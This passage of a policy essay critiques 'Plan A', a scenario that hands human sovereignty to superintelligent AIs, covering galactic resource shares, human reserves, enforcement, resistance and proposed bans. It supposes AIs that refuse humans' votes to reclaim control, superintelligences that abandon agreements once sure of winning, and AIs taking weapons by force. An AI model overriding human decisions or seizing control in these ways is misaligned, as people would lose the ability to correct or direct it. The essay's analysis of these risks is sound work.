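The scenario's epilogue and its supplement on space governance deal with resources beyond Earth. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, an essay by a critic who likes most of Plan A, describes a system in which people receive claims on these resources and may sell them. A tenth goes to people who behaved altruistically. Everyone has "Universal Rights" regardless of what they own, and the rules also forbid slavery and torture. With about 4 billion galaxies within reach, an equal division would give each living person roughly half a galaxy.

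The critic objects that rich people would buy up the claims. After the Soviet Union fell, Russians received vouchers for shares in state companies. Most sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled the companies. In the epilogue, people who sell their galaxies remain rich by the standards of 2026 but become a permanent underclass. The critic argues that this is worse than owning fewer luxuries, because energy eventually determines how long someone can live. Someone with a thousand galaxies could keep a mind running about a thousand times as long as someone with one.

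This objection is strong for uploads, which could use up a galaxy's energy over trillions of years. It is much weaker for biological humans who stay on Earth, since no number of galaxies would let an unmodified body live for a million years. They would have more to fear from the owners' power. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that a country or company that grabbed the solar system's unclaimed resources could have a billion times as much energy as the Earth gets from sunlight, and might then dominate everyone else. Humans on Earth would not be safe from such an owner unless both were subject to the same courts.

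The critic proposes forbidding people to sell their claims, as many countries forbid them to sell their organs. Another proposal is to divide up only what lies within 1,000 light-years now, and to hold a new competition or public process for each further shell of the same thickness, so that errors in one round could be corrected in the next. The first region contains very roughly 10 million stars, or one for every 800 people, and the next shell has seven times its volume. The supplement itself considers a similar scheme, in which people would distribute a tenth of the resources at once, another tenth after a century and another after a millennium.

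### Why a ten-thousandth might be enough

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom give the best-known argument for sharing in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021). They ask what people should do if it becomes possible to create "super-beneficiaries", digital minds that get far more wellbeing than humans from the same resources. Under a moral theory that simply adds up wellbeing, these minds would get everything, but most humans would prefer to keep everything for humans.

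Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing the world's resources:

| Humans' share | Digital minds' share | Value if we add up all wellbeing | Value to ordinary humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | Very low | Best |
| 0% | 100% | Best | Worst |
| 0.01% | 99.99% | About 99.99% of the best | Perhaps more than 90% of the best |

The last division is nearly ideal for both sides. Digital minds give up only a ten-thousandth of what they could have had, and that share of an enormous economy would still make all humans very rich. Humans give up nearly everything else, but they would hardly notice, because someone who already has good health, a fine house and plenty of time gains little from more wealth.

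The human share can shrink as the economy grows. The following figures are for a human population that stays the same size.

| Size of the economy compared with today's | Share that would match today's average income | Share that would give ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 200 times | 0.5% | 5% |
| 10,000 times | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 times | 0.0001% | 0.001% |

A ten-thousandth would therefore be far too little at the end of the 2030s in Plan A, because it would pay people only a fiftieth of what they earn now. A sensible agreement would start with a much larger share and let it shrink as the economy grew. It would also reserve land, water and sunlight for people, in case machines bid up the price. Sunlight would not be scarce in the long run, since a ten-thousandth of the Sun's output is about 220,000 times what the Earth receives.

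By the same numbers, if humans value the division at 90 percent of having everything, they should prefer it to any fight they have less than a 90 percent chance of winning. Digital minds should prefer it unless their chance of winning is above 99.99 percent, but superintelligences might well be that confident. The argument therefore gives people a good reason to make an agreement early, while either side could still lose, but gives the stronger side a much weaker reason to keep it later. By then, the AIs would have to want to keep the agreement or have reason to fear someone who wanted it kept.

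### What a reserve would need

A reserve is whatever an agreement sets aside for biological humans, whether a planet, an income or both. If each person owns a part and can sell it, the reserve may disappear in a generation, as the Russian vouchers did, and a persuasive AI could speed this up. If nobody can sell, people who leave cannot take their share with them, and whoever manages the whole reserve gains power over them. One compromise would let people spend the income but not sell the land.

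The promise also needs an enforcer. Until the handover, Plan A relies on the two great powers to watch each other, and it includes what the project calls "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side could destroy the other's AI computers if the agreement broke down. After the handover, AIs would be the enforcers, and ITmedia reports that they would keep checking each new generation of AIs. This could work, but for the promise to have a 90 percent chance of lasting a thousand generations, each generation would need a 99.99 percent chance of passing it on.

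A commenter on the critic's essay doubts that a reserve can last alongside great inequality, because the rich would get the law changed in their favour. Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* similarly expects power to pass to those who can pay for the most computing. These claims don't rule out a strong enough enforcer, but they suggest that a promise from many owners of similar strength would be safer than one from a single owner.

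If uploads could vote, a single one could copy itself until its copies outnumbered all living humans, and the copies could then vote to abolish the reserve. Another commenter pointed out that copying would also break any system that gives each new person a share of the galaxies. The critic answered that the law could treat all the copies as one entity. That would work well at first, but after fifty years the copies may have different friends, jobs and opinions, and it would be unfair to make a million different people share one vote. It might be better to let the copies vote on their own affairs and to require separate consent from biological humans for any change to the reserve.

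Finally, the agreement needs rules for people who change form. If nine in ten people uploaded and each kept a share of the land, the rest would have a tenth of the Earth, perhaps in scattered plots between data centres. But if uploading meant giving up everything, people might stay in failing bodies to keep their homes. The agreement could let uploads keep their income and leave the land to those who remain. It would still need an arbitrary line for people like Leila, who change one part at a time, and a rule on whether someone who had crossed it could come back.

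*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists the rights of digital beings and the division of resources beyond Earth among the unsolved challenges. These two are hard to solve separately, because how large a share each person should get depends on who counts as a person.

### Teslo on self-determination

A perfectly enforced reserve might still be a poor future. Teslo objects that even the hopeful plans turn people into "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation whose direction they no longer choose. She doesn't see what democracy would mean in such a civilisation, or when most of humanity would have agreed to live in one. She also asks how people would remain useful to one another once machines did everything better.

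Her worry about usefulness is the easiest to answer. A machine may know more bedtime stories than a father, but his daughter may still want to hear them from him. People need their friends partly because of the friendship itself, so a better conversationalist would not simply replace them. This answer does not cover the many people who now feel useful mainly at work, and it assumes that children who grow up with AI companions will still want their parents. But it is a reason to think that losing jobs would not by itself make human relationships pointless.

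Consent is a harder question. Voters in 2040 could agree to the transfer, but people born in 2140 would have to live with it. Ordinary constitutions also bind later generations, but those generations can amend them. An irreversible transfer would take away that choice. Plan A's supporters can reply that human extinction would take it away too, and that people alive in 2140 would at least have gained something from the bargain.

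Teslo also discusses a later essay in which Alexander describes several kinds of handover and, as she reads him, prefers the one he calls "God". He writes that if people had satisfied themselves that a godlike AI was fully aligned, "I'd rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". This would give the AI far more authority than if it guarded the missiles and left policy to humans. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that such an AI was benevolent. Plan A proposes years of research by closely guarded AIs, followed if possible by a mathematical proof. A proof would help only if people had correctly described what they wanted, which mathematicians can't check for them.

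### Whether people would resist

Torres thinks supporters of Plan A have given too little thought to how the world would move from human rule to AI rule. In Torres's view, nearly everyone alive would oppose the change, and the attempt might lead to war. Torres offers this as a hypothesis about what could happen and personally supports only debate and persuasion.

A dividend of $1.6 million would certainly win some people over, but others would take the money and still object to machines commanding the army, for religious or patriotic reasons. Some opposition would therefore remain even after the public understood what was on offer, contrary to what some people expect. If just 1 percent of humanity were willing to fight, that would be 83 million people, several times the number serving in the world's armed forces.

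Opponents of the handover would have to act early. In ITmedia's account, AI and robots already do about 85 percent of work by 2035, so a general strike would achieve little by then, and after the handover the AIs would also command the armed forces. Anyone who understood this timetable would have a reason to resist before 2040, perhaps before the AIs had proved trustworthy. Governments could make early resistance less likely by promising to proceed only if they won a referendum, and by keeping that promise if they lost.

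Nuclear states are a more serious obstacle than crowds. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and Alexander's plan for preventing war works fully only if all nine hand them over. If Russia or Pakistan refused, the AIs could leave a dangerous arsenal in human hands or take it by force. An AI that used force against people who had never consented would be hard to tell from one taking over.

These difficulties make Plan A less likely to work as written, but they don't show that another plan would do better. In *Plan A*, Larsen (2026) admits to "tons of uncertainty" and invites others to write out rival plans in the same detail. That is a fair request, because writing a plan out year by year can reveal problems that are easy to miss in a short proposal.

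### Not building superintelligence

The obvious alternative is not to build superintelligence. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues for this in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He wants governments to stop anyone from building AI that is highly autonomous, general and capable all at once, mainly by limiting the computing power used for any one system. Companies could still make AI tools that help people with particular tasks. Biological humans would then not need a reserve, because no AI would be able to displace them.

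The Statement on Superintelligence, which the institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it could be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Many well-known AI researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

In an open letter to the psychologist Steven Pinker, which Torres quotes, Alexander writes that banning smarter-than-human AI forever would condemn us to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". Bostrom would call the permanent childhood a crunch, a future in which humans live on but never become more than human.

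The comparison with childhood is poor, because people without superintelligence would still make discoveries and correct their own mistakes, as adults do. Humans would be much more like children if they lived under the care of far cleverer beings that controlled all the weapons.

The argument about an early grave is better. Alexander mentions nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which superintelligence might prevent. If, for illustration, such dangers gave humanity a 0.1 percent chance of dying out each year, the total risk would be about 1 percent over ten years but 63 percent over a thousand. A short delay would therefore add little risk, whereas a permanent ban could be very dangerous unless people found other ways to reduce the risk. Aguirre can reply that better tools and wiser governments might do that.

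People alive today would suffer from a delay sooner. About 60 million people die every year. If superintelligence would end all these deaths at once, about 600 million people, or 7 percent of humanity, would die during a ten-year delay who could have been saved. ITmedia reports that the project's researchers put the chance of AI causing human extinction at between 10 and 30 percent. Even on that very generous assumption about medicine, such a delay would save more of the people now living than would be lost if it reduced this chance by more than 7 percentage points. Plan A's AIs would also cure many diseases during the delay. But under a permanent ban, nearly everyone now alive would die at an ordinary age.

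Alexander's argument does not apply to the Statement, because the Statement's ban, like Plan A's delay, has conditions for ending. But under the Statement, superintelligence would stay unbuilt if scientists or the public were never convinced. Plan A's supporters aim to be ready within a decade or two, because they think the agreement will collapse after that.

That expectation may be right, but it is not a reason to prefer building superintelligence if governments could make a ban last. It is also a problem for both plans, since each needs inspectors who can find nearly all the world's chips. A ban would have to hold for longer, and if factories kept making better chips in the meantime, AI would advance even faster once the ban failed. Governments could also limit chip production, at some cost to the rest of the economy.

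### Whether comfort without control is survival

Suppose Plan A succeeds. In 2100, eight billion healthy people live on a green Earth, have children and spend their dividends. Whenever they vote to take back the sovereignty layer, their AIs refuse, because the AIs correctly judge that people would use it badly.

It would be strange to say that these people had not survived just because they had no control over the direction of their civilisation, since most humans in history had none either. A peasant in 1300 could not choose her king or question her lord, but she still lived a human life. A single voter today has less than a billionth of the world's votes.

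But the peasant's lord was also human, and her descendants eventually got rid of the lords. Control stayed with people and could pass from one group to another. In the imagined future, no humans have it. A closer comparison is a healthy adult whom a court has placed under guardianship, with no right ever to ask for its removal. He is alive and may be safer and richer than before, and his guardian may be wise, but he can no longer decide what to do with his life when the guardian disagrees.

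How much he has lost depends on which decisions the guardian leaves to him. Someone who chooses his own friends, work, home and religion keeps most of what people ordinarily mean by running their own life. The policy layer could leave whole countries in that position, free to run their own schools, build cathedrals or ban AI companions, even if their neighbours chose differently. In a reserve where AIs also made these decisions, people would be just as numerous and well fed, but they would have much less of their own to pass on to their children.
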